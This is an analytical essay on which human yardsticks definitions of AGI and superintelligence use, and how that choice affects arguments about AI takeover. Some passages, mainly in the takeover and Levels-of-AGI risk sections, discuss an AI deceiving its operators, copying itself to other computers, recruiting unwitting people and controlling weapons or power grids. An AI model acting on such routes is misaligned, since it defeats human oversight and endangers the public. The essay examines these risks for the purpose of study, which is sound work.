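# Superhuman compared with whom? The human yardsticks in definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and what they imply for AI takeover

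## What a comparison class is, and why takeover arguments depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that reaches a stated human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, roughly those a person could do at a desk. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds a stated human level across nearly all such tasks. Both are defined by comparison with people, but authors choose different people, such as a typical adult, the best member of each profession, the paid workforce, a large organisation or humanity as a whole. The people a definition uses as its yardstick are its comparison class. The choice matters for arguments about AI takeover because an AI that outperforms any one person poses a very different threat from one that outperforms all of humanity working together, yet the same term can refer to both.

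Suppose a company builds an AI system that beats every living specialist at that specialist's own job, reading heart scans better than the best cardiologist and drafting contracts better than the best contract lawyer. The company can run many copies, or instances, of the system at once, but they work badly together, so an organisation of ten thousand engineers still beats them at a large job such as designing an airliner. Under *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 classification by Google DeepMind researchers, this system is a superintelligence, because the top level requires only that a system outperform every skilled individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, reserves the word for systems that exceed large groups of experts, so this system does not qualify. It describes its threshold as similar to the older top level, with groups in place of individuals.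 Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers.

### The elements of a definition

A definition of this kind has to settle which people the machine must match or beat, on which tasks, by what margin, and under what conditions of time, tools and cost. Genewein and colleagues address nearly all of this. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a large corporation or a whole specialised research field, and the tasks are virtually everything that humans do. The AI has to outperform the group reliably and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts get ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. Their tools are limited to those of 2010 because people with unlimited tools could always build a superintelligence first and let it do the task, and then no machine would ever count as better than they are.

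Most definitions leave some of these elements unspecified, and the omissions can matter as much as the choice of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds to machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and to the full automation of labour only by 2116. The two questions involve the same people but set different requirements for the machines. Both dates look late now, but the 69-year gap shows how far wording alone can move a forecast.

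Cost is easy to leave out of a comparison. An AI that matches a good lawyer's brief after using a million dollars' worth of computing has matched the lawyer on quality but not on cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A system that is too expensive to meet a cost condition now could therefore meet it later without becoming more capable.

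In principle a measure of intelligence can do without people altogether. The Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, adds up an agent's performance over all computable tasks:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is agent $\pi$'s expected reward in task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the task, so simpler tasks count for more. The score is continuous, with no threshold for "human" or "superhuman", and nobody can compute it exactly. Genewein and colleagues use it as theoretical grounding but base their working definitions on comparisons with people.

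The sections below focus on one of the four elements, the people. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from a legal research institute, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The table gives eight definitions. Sarma and colleagues discuss three of them: the standard that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used in a survey of experts, a psychological test profile by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and "top human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), from forecasting work by Ryan Greenblatt. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes two more: a 1997 definition by Mark Gubrud, who was writing about international security, and the one in OpenAI's charter. The last row comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

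| Term and author | Year | Short wording | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom | 2016 | Carries out most professions at least as well as a typical human | A typical human |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | Matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A well-educated adult |
| AGI, Gubrud | 1997 | Rivals or surpasses the human brain; usable wherever industry or the military needs human intelligence | A human being, level unstated |
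| TED-AI, Greenblatt | 2024 | Matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals in each field |
| Superhuman level, *Levels of AGI* | 2023 | Outperforms 100% of skilled humans | Skilled adults, taken one at a time |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | 2018 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | The paid workforce (implied) |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | 2026 | Exceeds large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts |
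| Strong superintelligence, Bostrom | 2014 | Vastly above the combined capability of present humanity | Humanity as a whole |

The classes cannot be neatly ranked from least to most demanding. OpenAI's wording mentions only "humans", and the paid workforce is an inference from the phrase about economically valuable work. An AI could also pass that test while failing the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, if it did most paid jobs well but lacked a basic faculty, such as long-term memory, that those jobs did not need.

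### Terms with no comparison class

Some definitions of advanced AI set a threshold that doesn't refer to people. METR mentions two financial ones, $100 billion in profits and a 10 per cent growth rate for the world economy. The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" with no threshold at all. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Trump told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order defines the term as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. This covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, including a spam filter.

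The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That deadline passed on 28 November, and on 6 December Giella was still quoting the old statutory wording. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage would restore a threshold, but he did not say whose performance sets it.

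This could cause trouble in law. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover no product now on sale if it used Bostrom's strong sense of the word, but it would cover spam filters if it used the order's sense of Super Intelligence. Careful legislators would define the term in the statute, but LawAI points out that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, and the government is now trying to change the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". Definitions also affect policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

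### From outperforming people to taking control

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A cyberattack from which people recover in a month does not count, because the control does not last, and a deliberate decision by voters to hand some power to machines does not count, because they chose it. A general who seizes a country with the help of obedient AI has carried out a human coup rather than an AI takeover. Takeover does not require extinction, since people could survive under the control of AI. METR uses the broader phrase "loss of control" for a range from people passively giving up oversight to AI actively undermining it. Takeover belongs towards the active end of that range.

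Bostrom calls a position from which takeover is possible a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. A state or a company could hold one too. Because it is a lead, it depends on everyone else's strength as well as the holder's. An AI that would have had a decisive strategic advantage over the world of 2014 might not have one over a world in which people command many AIs of similar ability.

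Arguments from capability to takeover tend to share one form, in which C stands for a comparison class:

1. The AI outperforms C.
2. Whatever outperforms C could take control from humanity.
3. So the AI could take control from humanity.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject line 1 or line 2. A definition of AGI or superintelligence helps only with line 1, because it specifies what an AI must do to qualify. Line 2, the bridging premise, is a separate claim about power. The conclusion concerns only what the AI could do. Whether it would try depends on its goals, which the argument leaves open.

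Let C be a typical adult. On any given task, about half of all adults do better than the median adult, and many millions do better on most tasks. None of them can take over the world, so the bridging premise as stated is false for this class, however easily an AI satisfies line 1. An AI at the level of a bright person would still have advantages that the person lacks. Genewein and colleagues note that digital systems can read several books in seconds, run faster on better hardware, and copy themselves along with their memories. But an argument that relies on speed and copying uses a different premise, and it needs further claims about how many copies can run and how well they work together.

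If C is humanity as a whole, nobody can produce a counterexample, since nothing has ever outperformed all people combined. We also have reason to believe the bridging premise, because any defence against the AI would depend on human planning, research and coordination, and the AI is by assumption better at all of these. But Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation limit any system. People would also start out controlling the power stations, factories and weapons, and an AI would not gain control of them just by being better at cognitive tasks. Still, the premise is far more plausible for humanity than for a typical adult. Line 1, however, is far harder to satisfy, and also harder to test, because nobody can measure how well all of humanity would perform together.

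Part of this trade-off follows from logic alone. Suppose that any system that outperforms D also outperforms C. This should be true when C is a single adult, D is humanity, and the tasks, margin and conditions stay the same. The systems that outperform D are then a subset of those that outperform C. If every system in the larger set could take control, so could every system in the subset, but the reverse does not follow. Asserting the bridging premise for D is therefore a weaker commitment than asserting it for C. The opposite is true of line 1, because saying that an AI outperforms D is a stronger claim than saying that it outperforms C.

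A takeover argument can easily switch comparison classes halfway through. A writer cites evidence that AI beats individual professionals, calls the result superintelligence, and then relies on a bridging premise that is plausible only when the comparison is with humanity combined. Public uses of the term vary enough to allow this switch. Giella quotes a technology executive, Guy Zidkia, who defines superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds" in virtually every field. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's remark is close to a pure bridging premise and may well be true, though it is unclear what a thousand times smarter would mean. Because it depends on the size of the margin, it doesn't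 support the same conclusion about a system that only slightly surpasses the best human in each field, which would already be a superintelligence by Zidkia's definition.

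## Compared with one person: the typical adult, the educated adult and the best human

The simplest comparison class is a single person. Authors disagree about whether that person should be a typical adult, a well-educated adult or the best human in each field. With all three choices, a standard that covers many abilities soon describes somebody who doesn't exist, because people are good at different things.

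### The typical adult

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because "human-level intelligence" tended to put respondents off. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and their median estimates were a 50 per cent chance of such a machine by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

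One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is. The complaint was fair, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner, and a machine would need almost no skill to match a random adult at either job. Müller and Bostrom almost certainly meant that the machine must do as well as a typical surgeon, a typical pilot and so on through most professions. On that reading, the "typical human" is a different person in each job, and no human being has ever met the standard. They did regret leaving "most" vague, since it could mean most of the professions that exist or the ones that most working people do.

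*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, also asked about high-level machine intelligence but defined it differently, as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### The educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score it on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. A score of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

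| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

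GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. When scores are this uneven, the total depends heavily on how each ability is weighted. GPT-5 would score 63 per cent if long-term memory storage were left out, and 44 per cent if its weight were tripled. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for measuring breadth, but they don't follow from the psychology.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing for abilities that educated individuals frequently have, not for the combined knowledge of all educated people. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss at least one of these, so a score of 100 per cent may be out of reach for most of the people it is supposed to represent.

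In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say that earlier tests, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to an AI and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). The tasks cover eight basic faculties, such as attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and two that combine several of these, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, the researchers would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms.

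No real system has a score yet. Burnell and colleagues publish profiles of three hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google has opened a public contest to fill such gaps, described in its blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

The 57 per cent for GPT-5 is well out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues list no later model on their project's website, but other tests suggest that some of the weaknesses have shrunk. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, gives an AI interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, plan and remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September, using a standard setup that lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor,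 GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent, though only with a special setup. Whether saved notes should count as memory is partly a matter of definition. Burnell and colleagues would score the whole system with its tools, but they admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### The best human and the composite human

The third yardstick, the best human, is the oldest in the AI literature. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. In their survey, Müller and Bostrom also switched to this yardstick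 for superintelligence, asking how soon machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median respondent gave a 75 per cent chance of this within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they can do things that no individual can. His reasons were that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The rule treats groups of people and groups of computers a little unequally, since Bostrom allowed an ensemble of networked computers to count as one intellect.

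Both definitions require more than surpassing one exceptional person. To surpass every individual at everything, a machine has to beat the best chess player at chess, the best composer at composing and the best surgeon at surgery. The comparison is with a composite human, an imagined person who matches the best real person in every field. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay on AI policy, defines "full" AGI as performing at top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, and adds that "No human has this type of intelligence". It suggests picturing the ten most capable people you know of, combined into one.

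A composite doesn't have to be brilliant to be rare. Take 20 abilities and ask how many people are at or above the median in all of them. If the abilities were independent, each would be a coin toss, and the share would be

$$0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one person in a million. That would be a few thousand adults in the whole world.

In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. If all 20 abilities were perfectly correlated, half of all people would be at or above the median in every one. The true share lies between that and the figure for independent abilities. Suppose that the abilities follow bell curves and that every pair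 has a correlation of 0.5. Each score is then the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all the abilities and one specific to that ability. A person is above the median in everything if the shared part is large enough to make up for the worst of the 20 specific parts. The chance of this is the same as the chance that one particular number is the lowest of 21 independent draws from the same bell curve, which is 1 in 21.

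A correlation of 0.5 between abilities therefore raises the share of people who reach the median in all 20 from one in a million to nearly 5 per cent. That is still a small minority, and it shrinks as the list of abilities grows. With 200 abilities and the same correlation, it would be 1 person in 201. For professions the share is effectively zero, because nobody has time to train in surgery, flying, contract law and a few hundred other fields. Only about one person in 700,000 would be in the top 1 per cent for all 20 abilities at a correlation of 0.5, and nobody is the best in the world at all of them.

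This affects how to read a percentile profile. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of their sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But a system exactly at the median in all ten would have an unusually even profile. Again assuming correlations of 0.5, it would match or beat only 1 person in 11 in every faculty. Another 1 in 11 would match or beat the system in every faculty, and everyone else would be better at some things and worse at others.

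### The 2026 dispute over whether AI already qualifies

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They use an informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that "by reasonable standards" such systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

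Their main argument is that it is unfair to demand that a machine know everything and never make mistakes, since no person meets that standard. In the University of California's announcement of the comment, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached the lower two tiers, and they consider the highest unnecessary for general intelligence.

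Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 at 57 per cent of the way to an educated adult. The two groups disagree less about the facts than about how to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability on their list, so a system that scores zero for long-term memory fails. Chen and colleagues weigh the evidence as a whole and treat no single test as decisive, so a system with outstanding mathematics can qualify despite a poor memory. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, defends the more lenient approach by comparing language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss. We wouldn't say that such patients lack general intelligence. But we also wouldn't expect one of them to carry out a plan that takes months, and for AI takeover that limitation matters more than whether a system counts as generally intelligent.

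*Nature* then printed replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are poor evidence of that. They describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers, a difference that a simple accuracy score would miss.

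Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 on how few workplace tasks AI could do. They also play down AI's solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open mathematics problems as fast recombination of known techniques, an argument that is less convincing now that AI systems have settled much deeper problems.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that it is unfair to compare AI with people at all. Vannacci argues that we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without intelligence, whereas we have no such explanation for people. But brains presumably have a mechanism too, and if neuroscientists described it completely, Vannacci's test would seem to imply that people are not intelligent either. Vannacci could answer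 that human intelligence is exempt because the concept comes from us, but then no machine that we understood could ever count as intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the comments at Daily Nous. A gigantic look-up table could in principle give a sensible answer to anything typed into it, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but how good that evidence is depends on what else we know. A quick look is enough to recognise an apple in a shop, unless you know people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

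Much of this dispute doesn't matter for takeover. A look-up table that could out-plan every general would be as dangerous as an intelligent machine that could do the same. But two of the disputed points matter because they concern what a system can do. One is reliability in new situations, which is the core of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The other is agency. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, but argue that a system can be intelligent without them, like an oracle that only answers questions. An oracle could meet their standard of general intelligence and still be unable to take over anything by itself.

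### Whether people are a usable yardstick

Some critics reject the human comparison altogether. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" is not a defined reference point, because people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results, and no fixed budget of time and resources. Majumdar also proves that an AI can lose its AGI status through an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. For example, if the bar is success on 95 per cent of tasks and an AI manages 96, shifting two percentage points of weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails lowers its score to 94, and it no longer qualifies.

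Most of this is a reason to state the comparison precisely. The protocol from Burnell and colleagues specifies the population, tools and conditions, and by publishing a full profile they avoid relying on a single threshold. In Majumdar's example, the AI's label changes while its abilities stay the same. People can still dispute the choice of tasks, but a ten-part profile at least shows readers what went into it. Chen and colleagues take a looser approach, accepting that any exact threshold is arbitrary but saying that we can still recognise clear cases, such as a person on one side and a pocket calculator on the other.

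Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are the wrong yardstick, however carefully defined. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we seem general to ourselves only because we can't see what we are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so he is bad at chess by any standard other than the human one. They would aim instead for AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any important task people do, and also do useful things people can't.

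Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right, but this does little to weaken the human yardstick. Comparing AI with people doesn't require people to be general, and Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal still makes that comparison, since it requires AI to exceed humans at important tasks.

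Humans are also the natural comparison for takeover, because the AI would have to overcome them. To beat Carlsen, a chess program only has to play better than he does, even though both are far from perfect play. The objection does identify a limitation, however, because a test made up of human tasks will not detect abilities that no human has, and some of those could help an AI gain control.

### What an individual comparison implies about takeover

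Surveys have paired this yardstick with questions about catastrophe for half a century. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach "adult human level". Of those who answered a question about the eventual takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent on average. The question assumed only that machines at the level of a typical human would exist at some point, and asked about their impact "in the long run". Müller and Bostrom treat the answers as being about superintelligence. Many respondents probably did have superintelligence in mind, and if so, they were worried about later and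 much stronger machines than the question described.

An AI that matches an educated adult is no closer to takeover than one that matches a typical adult, since the world already has hundreds of millions of well-educated people. The composite human is harder to judge because nobody has ever been the best at everything, so there is no direct counterexample in history to the claim that such a person could take over, but little support for it either. A single mind working at human speed has only 24 hours in a day, and its opponents could divide the work among thousands of specialists, each nearly as good in their own field.

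Speed quickly changes the comparison with one person. Keep the Future Human considers AIs running at 100 times human speed. One copy working around the clock would do 876,000 hours of human-equivalent thinking a year, about as much as 440 full-time employees, and would finish a ten-year individual project in just over eight days. It would be a formidable competitor for a medium-sized company, but still far from outperforming humanity. Running many copies would multiply the hours again, if they could work together. Neither advantage depends on being smarter than the best human, since an AI of ordinary ability running at the same speed would have the same number of hours.

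Good's argument for rapid progress has a similar gap. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses any person at such activities could design even better machines. It could, but AI is now designed by organisations of hundreds or thousands of people. A system that beats the best individual designer might still improve AI more slowly than the company that built it, in which case it would add to progress without setting off a runaway process. To outpace the company, it would also need to run faster or in more copies.

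Seizing power also depends on position. People who have seized control of countries commanded soldiers or held an office that others obeyed. They were not the best in the world at everything, and some were not especially good at anything except politics. An AI with control of weapons or a power grid would have some of the same advantage, even if its general ability was no better than an ordinary person's.

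## Compared with skilled professionals: the percentiles in DeepMind's Levels of AGI

A typical adult is neither a surgeon nor a pilot, so a fairer test of a machine's skill at those jobs compares it with people who do them. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) take this approach in their *Levels of AGI* classification. They reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, including Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They noted that this description doesn't make clear which tasks or which people it means. In their own classification, they compare a machine with adults who already have the skill, ranked by percentile.

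### The five levels

The current version of the framework, from September 2025, rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Bar | Narrow example |
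|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

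A general system at Level 5 is an ASI. This threshold is lower than the one in DeepMind's 2026 definition, which uses groups of experts as the yardstick. The definition of Level 5 omits the word "skilled", which makes no difference because the best person at a task is skilled at it. Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they think describes it better.

Chess and Go programs show the difference between the top two levels, Exceptional and Superhuman. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, but each lost a game in its match, which may be why *Levels of AGI* ranks both only as Exceptional. It ranks Stockfish, a chess program that no person can hope to beat, as Superhuman.

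A general system has to reach the bar on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to say how many that is, but they expect the share to be very high and short of 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. If the share were 90 per cent, a system could be in the top 1 per cent at 90 tasks out of 100, hopeless at the other ten, and still be an Exceptional AGI. For takeover, being unable to carry out a plan over several months would matter much more than being unable to write limericks.

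The framework includes no test, so nobody can officially rate a system. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Emerging AGI in September 2023, because the systems were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. The 2025 revision kept that judgment, which doesn't show how current models would rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI more exactly, as a system that beats the professional at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of tasks.

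### Who counts as skilled

Because the percentiles cover only people who have the skill, the comparison group changes from task to task. For writing in English, it is every adult who is literate and fluent in English, and for heart surgery it is heart surgeons. The 2026 protocol by Burnell and colleagues instead uses the same sample of adults for every task.

The same percentile can therefore be easy to reach in one field and very hard in another. Suppose that only the most able thousandth of adults have a certain skill. Only one adult in two thousand is as good as the median person in this group. A system that matches that person is rated only Competent, yet it ranks far higher among all adults than a system rated Exceptional at a skill everyone has, where the threshold is the top one in a hundred.

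A percentile also depends on who counts as having the skill. Hundreds of millions of people know the rules of chess, but only a couple of thousand have ever become grandmasters. A program as good as the median person who knows the rules would play badly, while one as good as the median grandmaster would beat almost anyone. Morris and colleagues seem to break their own rule, which is to compare a system with people who have the skill, when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert. They give it that rating because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the comparison should be with people who can draw.

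Tools make the comparison group even harder to define. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in it may use tools, and suggest that this could depend on the task. They argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, lawyers and programmers should be allowed the AI they use at work. The bar would then rise each time AI improved, and a new model might be compared with people assisted by the previous one.

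At Level 5, some tasks have no human competitors. Morris and colleagues imagine an ASI that decodes thoughts from brain signals or communicates with animals. Such a system would outperform all humans at these tasks by default, and the lower percentiles have no meaning for them.

### From percentiles to distances

A percentile gives the share of people a system beats, but not by how much. Converting percentiles into distances requires an assumption about how skill varies, usually that it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances on this curve are measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The Competent bar is at the average, the Expert bar is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and the Exceptional bar is 2.33 above it. The best person in a profession of a million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above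 the average, and a system has to exceed that to be Superhuman.

By this measure, the Exceptional bar is slightly closer to the average professional than to the best one. Counting people leads to a similar conclusion and doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. In a profession of a million people, 10,000 are above the Exceptional bar. They would all be more skilled than an AI that only just reached the bar, and any of them could in principle check its work or help defend against it.

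The skill needed to reach the Superhuman level also depends on how many people a system must outperform. In a field of a thousand people, the best will be only about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so a system can become Superhuman there with less skill than in a larger field, unless the smaller field is more selective.

A normal distribution is a poor assumption for some kinds of work. Suppose instead that researchers' output follows a power law, so that people who produce ten times as much are a hundred times rarer. Someone at the Exceptional bar then produces about seven times as much as the median researcher, but the best in a million produces roughly a hundred times as much as the person at the bar. In such a field, an AI could be in the top 1 per cent and still contribute very little compared with the leaders. On a task with a maximum score, such as checking a short page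 for spelling mistakes, the median professional and the best one score almost the same.

Level 5 has no upper limit either. A program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that never loses a game both outperform 100 per cent of humans, so percentiles can't be used to distinguish them. If the people opposing an AI have more computers, money or soldiers than it has, a narrow lead in skill may help it little, whereas an enormous one might make up for a lot.

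### Extreme risk and the AI's operators

Morris and colleagues link their levels to different kinds of risk. Below Expert AGI, they expect harm to come mostly from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, they expect job losses and economic disruption, but also fewer botched tasks. They think concerns about existential risk are most likely to arise at Exceptional AGI and ASI. They also expect each role people give AI to bring its own risks.

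| Role of the AI | Level likely to make it possible | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Competent narrow AI | Loss of human skills, disruption of industries |
| Consultant | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| Expert that leads the work | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, widespread listlessness |
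| Fully autonomous agent | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. People choose an AI's role, so they could keep even an Exceptional AGI as a tool. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous agent to behave well without constant oversight and to know when to consult people, but people may give that role to a system that does neither.

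"Levels of AGI" places extreme risk at the top two levels because an AI with a badly specified goal might deceive "its human operators" once it is better than they are at many kinds of work. This compares the AI with the people running it, perhaps a few dozen or a few thousand employees of one company. Deceiving them would remove an important safeguard, but the rest of humanity would still be there, including police forces, armies and rival companies with their own AIs. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, a British bank, with losses he had hidden from his supervisors, but he still went to prison.

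An AI may have more options after a successful deception than Leeson had. It might copy itself to other computers or recruit people who don't know what they are dealing with. But each is a further step in the argument and needs its own support. The bridging premise that "whatever outperforms its operators could take control from humanity" is no better than the same claim with any other group of a few thousand people in place of the operators.

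The reason also barely distinguishes Level 4 from lower levels. Every operator is skilled in only a few fields, so a Competent AGI (Level 2), which matches the median skilled adult in most fields, would already outperform any one operator at most tasks that operator has never learned. If the danger comes from outperforming operators on a broad range of tasks, it could begin at Level 2. If it comes instead from being better at deceiving operators than they are at detecting deception, the AI's level in that one skill matters more than its overall rating. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that it could be dangerous for a system to master chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

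"Levels of AGI" says that the concerns are most likely to emerge at Level 4, not that takeover follows there, and it calls for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. As a rough guide to when developers should start to worry about deception, Level 4 is reasonable and perhaps somewhat late.

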